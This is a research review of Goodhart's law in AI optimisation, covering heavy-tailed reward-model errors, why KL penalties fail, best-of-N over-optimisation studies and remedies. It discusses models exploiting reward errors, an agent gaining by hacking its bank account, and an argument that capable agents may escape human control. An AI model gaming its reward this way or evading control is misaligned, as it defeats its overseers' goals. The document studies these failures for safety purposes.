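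Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected goal among the selected candidates approaches (η/m)^(b−1), which tends to zero as m grows. This is strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense, yet the proxy can look good beforehand. For η = 1 and b = 5, the overall correlation between M and G is 0.88. The goal averages 1 across all candidates, rises to 6.3 in about the top one in 1,000, falls back to 1 by about the top one in 38,000, and is only 0.02 in the top one in 160,000. The fall is far quicker than in Theorem 6, but it is easier to anticipate because the average error is visibly larger for bad candidates.

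They draw a surprising conclusion from the formula, which is that a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. At a threshold of 100 with η = 1, the expected goal is about 1 in 10,000 for b = 3 but 1 in 100 million for b = 5. However, these thresholds do not represent equal amounts of selection. The share of candidates who pass a high threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so in both cases

E[G | M > m] ≈ α.

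If the committee keeps one candidate in 100 million, the threshold is 10,000 for b = 3 and 100 for b = 5. The expected goal is about 1 in 100 million whichever exponent applies.

This happens because the error is η × T^(1/(b−1)), where T is a random quantity that depends on the goal but not on b. Changing b stretches or compresses the errors without changing which candidate has the largest one, so once errors dominate the scores, selection picks the same candidates whatever b is. Heavier tails therefore appear better only when compared at equal thresholds, and a committee would gain nothing from them.

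### Matching severity to the four mechanisms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy only as an effort to distinguish root causes, and do not assign their own theorems to its variants. Thomas and Kwa say their independent-error model describes the regressional variant. The other links in this table are interpretations.

| Variant | Counterpart in this work | Worst result so far | Basis of the link |
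|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Independent error | Theorem: goal returns to its unselected average | Thomas and Kwa |
| Extremal | Error whose distribution changes with the goal | Theorem: goal falls to its minimum | Interpretation |
| Causal | Deployment that changes users or markets | Simulation: 98% below the best choice | Interpretation |
| Adversarial | Attackers who poison data | None | Interpretation |

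Even the regressional variant, which Garrabrant considered the most benign, can be strong in the 2024 sense when the noise follows a power law. If that noise is independent of the goal, the variant can't be strong in the 2025 sense.

Extremal Goodhart matches Theorem 6 less closely. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes when the measure passes a certain point, whereas in Theorem 6 the error's distribution changes with the goal. In both cases, the highest scores come from a region where the measure works differently. Dependence between the error and the goal is not enough to cause this, as the jointly normal case shows.

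The recommender resembles causal Goodhart because its output changes the user it is meant to satisfy. But the designers' mistake is a wrong number in their model of that change, so one could also call it extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, from the same research group, address causality more directly. They distinguish three causal structures, including the familiar one in which a hidden factor influences both goal and proxy, and conclude that a model that learns without accounting for the causal structure can become misaligned with the true goal.

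El-Mhamdi and Hoang only raise the possibility that an attacker could insert data designed to make the error's tail heavier. They point to medical misinformation that social media algorithms amplify because it attracts engagement. Such an attacker would choose the tail, so data from before the attack would give little warning of it. Majka and El-Mhamdi do not model an adversary and leave the problem to future work.

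## Heavy-tailed errors in language-model training, 2023 to 2026

Thomas and Kwa independently found in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (May 2023) that heavy-tailed errors can cancel all the gains from optimisation, whereas light-tailed errors do not. Their result is similar to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. They and others have since asked which kind of error occurs in language-model training.

### The tail condition

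Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives the exact condition. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's, by enough that for some p greater than 1

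t^p × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) → 0 as t grows.

The average goal among the selected candidates then falls back to its unselected value.

When G and ξ both follow power laws, P(G > t) falls as t^(−(γ−1)) and P(ξ > t) as t^(−(β−1)), so the expression behaves like t^(p − (γ − β)). A suitable p exists exactly when γ − β is greater than 1, which agrees with the corrected boundary for El-Mhamdi and Hoang's fifth theorem. If γ − β equals 1, the average goal approaches a constant above its unselected value, because rare candidates with a very large goal value still contribute a fixed amount to the average.

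For light-tailed errors, Thomas and Kwa require P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) to tend to zero. The goal's average value then rises without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit. Normal errors meet the ratio condition, but exponential errors do not, since their ratio is constant. For example, if the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.5, the goal's average value levels off at 2.

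### Why a KL penalty does not help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. This is more common than discarding every output below a threshold. They also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the original model.

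Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty cannot do this job if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. Suppose that errors above t have probability t^(−k), with k greater than 1. Now let the trained model copy the original, except that it produces those outputs with probability 1/√t. Each one is worth at least t, so the average reward rises by about √t or more. The KL cost is at most

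(1/√t) × ln(t^k/√t) = (k − ½) × ln t/√t,

which tends to zero because √t grows faster than ln t. The table compares this cost with the cost of the same change under lighter tails. It uses k = 3, an exponential error with mean 1 and a normal error with standard deviation 1, and gives KL in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved | Reward added | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
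|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.22 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The proof uses a smaller shift, to a probability of c/t, which raises the average reward by about c for any constant c. It does not need the error to be independent of the goal. If the goal is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the goal's average near the original model's, so the enormous reward brings no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic", though in the 2025 terminology it would usually count as weak. The failure would also be hard to notice because, as the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) points out, such a model behaves like the original almost all the time.

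The KL penalty works when the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal. With a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(M/w), up to a constant. Since the measure M is the sum of the goal G and the error ξ, this factor is the product of e^(G/w) and e^(ξ/w), and G has the same distribution as it would under an exact measure with the same w. If G and ξ are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, a KL divergence of 10 nats raises the average of G by 4 and the average error by only 1. If the error is heavy-tailed, e^(ξ/w) has an infinite average and no best policy exists.

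The theorem shows that bad policies with a high reward exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, in which case performance on the goal may improve too. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a fixed value during training. Once the reward is large, they argue, making rare errors more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

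### What the scores of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They measured the distribution of the scores, because measuring the errors would require knowing the true quality of every text. The scores could be light-tailed even if the errors were heavy-tailed, provided that true quality was also heavy-tailed and cancelled the errors out, but they consider this unlikely.

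Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's but still consistent with a light-tailed distribution. Llama's texts are the more relevant test, because training to raise these scores would not start from a model that writes random tokens.

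Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran an algorithm that changes a text token by token to raise its score. After 1,000 steps the best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output, and Llama's chance of writing it was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.019 in average reward. (The paper gives 0.026 for this gain, which doesn't match its own scores.) Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would produce the same KL divergence and raise the average reward far more.

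These results are consistent with light tails, but Kwa and colleagues were not reassured, because their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and a sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about outputs rarer than 1 in 16,000. In earlier experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it happens because the errors depend on quality.

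Future rewards may have heavier tails, especially if developers base them on real-world outcomes. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit bugs in physics simulations sometimes obtain values thousands of times larger than normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth. A tiny chance of hacking its bank account could outweigh everything else in that expectation.

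### What happens to true quality

Two studies from October 2026 provide more direct evidence because they check whether the selected answers are correct. Both use best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward. The selection fraction is roughly 1/N, so a larger N means stronger optimisation.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern of the 2024 theorems (a steady rise, a plateau or a return to the unselected average) to the general case of goals with an upper limit. In simulations up to N = 512, errors with very heavy tails produced a downturn at all six levels of correlation tested. With a much milder power law, whose tail probability falls as t^(−30), quality was still rising at N = 512. Knowing that a tail is heavy is therefore not enough to tell whether harm will appear at any N that people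 use.

They then tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six pairings were all on MBPP+, a test of Python programming. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring program lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The drop was 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with the far larger Nemotron-340B.

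Heavy tails alone cannot explain these losses, because selection can do worse than a random choice only when the error depends on the goal. Starling-7B also belongs to the same family as the model whose scores on ordinary text looked normally distributed, so light-tailed scores on one kind of text evidently offer little protection on another.

The spread of the scores in the tail was a poor predictor of where limiting N would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.355, compared with 0.983 for the accuracy of the top-ranked answers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing them can change the tail without changing which answer is chosen. The size of the reward matters in training with a KL penalty, so the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are more relevant there.

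Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had 10,000 answers available for each problem, and six reward models to score them. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

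N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers differ by 1, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, N* is about 3,000, but at 1.5 it is only 7. Accuracy declines beyond N* and approaches zero as N grows. This is strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense, without any heavy tail. On the real scores, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings and kept improving in others.

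Neither study contradicts the finding that reward scores are light-tailed, but both make it less reassuring. The harm in these studies comes from errors that differ between right and wrong answers, and it can appear after very little selection.

### Is strong Goodhart the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion from the theorems. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error. Avoiding strong Goodhart would require the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely because human preferences are complex and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the measure omits. They therefore call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" and argue that optimisation needs a limit, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.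 Without a limit, they expect highly capable agents to escape human control, though this prediction requires further premises about how such agents behave.

Not knowing the tail is no reason to expect a heavy one rather than a light one. The argument therefore depends on the claim about dimensions, which is weak. The sum of many independent light-tailed errors is larger but still light-tailed. The total becomes heavy-tailed if one of the components is, or possibly if the errors multiply one another, but Maier and colleagues don't show that either happens. Their condition for safety is also too strict, because with a normal goal and independent normal errors, selection stays safe even when the errors are more spread out than the goal.

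The measurements don't support the default either, at least for moderate selection among outputs. Scores looked light-tailed where Kwa and colleagues could test them, and most of Gui and colleagues' pairings showed no harm at N = 32. However, Maier and colleagues write about selecting among possible trained models, and none of these studies measured errors across models. The failures on programming tasks give their conclusion some support, because an error that depends on the goal can do harm whether its tail is heavy or light.

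Their point about the breaking point is better supported. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. If only the top 1 in 10,000 answers are bad, they affect at most 0.3% of selections at N = 32 but about 63% at N = 10,000. A test at one level of optimisation therefore cannot guarantee safety at a much higher one. This is a good reason not to optimise far beyond the tested range, but Maier and colleagues want a broader limit. They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but choosing that margin requires some idea of where the breaking point lies.

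### Stopping early

The 2026 studies tested stopping rules based on the scores or accuracy of the answers, rather than on the overall correlation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum N for each risky pairing and the other half to check the result. Compared with always using N = 32, accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad pairings and by 0.9 points across all 65. A method that favours high-ranked answers without always taking the top one did about as well. The rule for choosing a maximum N requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

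The rule of Yano and colleagues needs no such labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling once N passes the estimated N*, but never before 32 answers. They report results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model whose scores often led to a decline in accuracy. On the problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N and used fewer answers. It did not improve accuracy where more sampling kept helping. It can also go wrong if incorrect answers have the higher average score, because it would then treat them as correct.

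Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead adjust how cautiously they select an answer to each prompt, based on the estimated tail of that prompt's scores. Their scores have an upper limit, so a "heavy" tail means that many answers score near the maximum. Gui and colleagues' poor results for score spread give reason to doubt such methods, but they lacked the data for a direct comparison.

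### Combining measures and limiting rewards

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's other main proposal is to combine several measures with independent errors, as a university does when it judges a student by several examinations. Averaging n equally noisy measures divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. (Their printed formula has a factor of 1/√n where it should have 1/n, and would imply no improvement.) But the error of the average still has a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed measure. If one of ten measures has errors that exceed t with probability t^(−3), an error of 10t in that measure shifts the average by t. Errors that large are 1,000 times rarer than errors of t, but their probability still falls in proportion to t^(−3), so harder selection eventually runs into the same problem.

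El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore recommend robust statistics, methods designed to resist extreme values, such as the median. Suppose five measures all have the t^(−3) tail. A single measure has an error of at least 100 once in a million cases, and the average about once in 25 million. The median has an error that large only if at least three measures do, which happens about once in 10¹⁷ cases. This last figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Reward models trained on similar human judgements may make the same large errors, and then the median would make them too.

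Later tests have not settled how much this helps. Two 2023 studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that combining reward models in an ensemble reduces over-optimisation, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that it does not eliminate the problem. Gui and colleagues cite both studies but did not test ensembles themselves.

For training with a KL penalty, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* offers two other remedies. One is to cap how much more likely any output may become. With a cap of 100, for example, outputs that occur once in a million cases can become no more common than one in 10,000. The other is to keep the reward within fixed limits, as researchers do when they clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Clipping has a drawback when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards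 would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Limiting the reward also doesn't change the result of best-of-N if the scores stay in the same order, because the same answer is still chosen.
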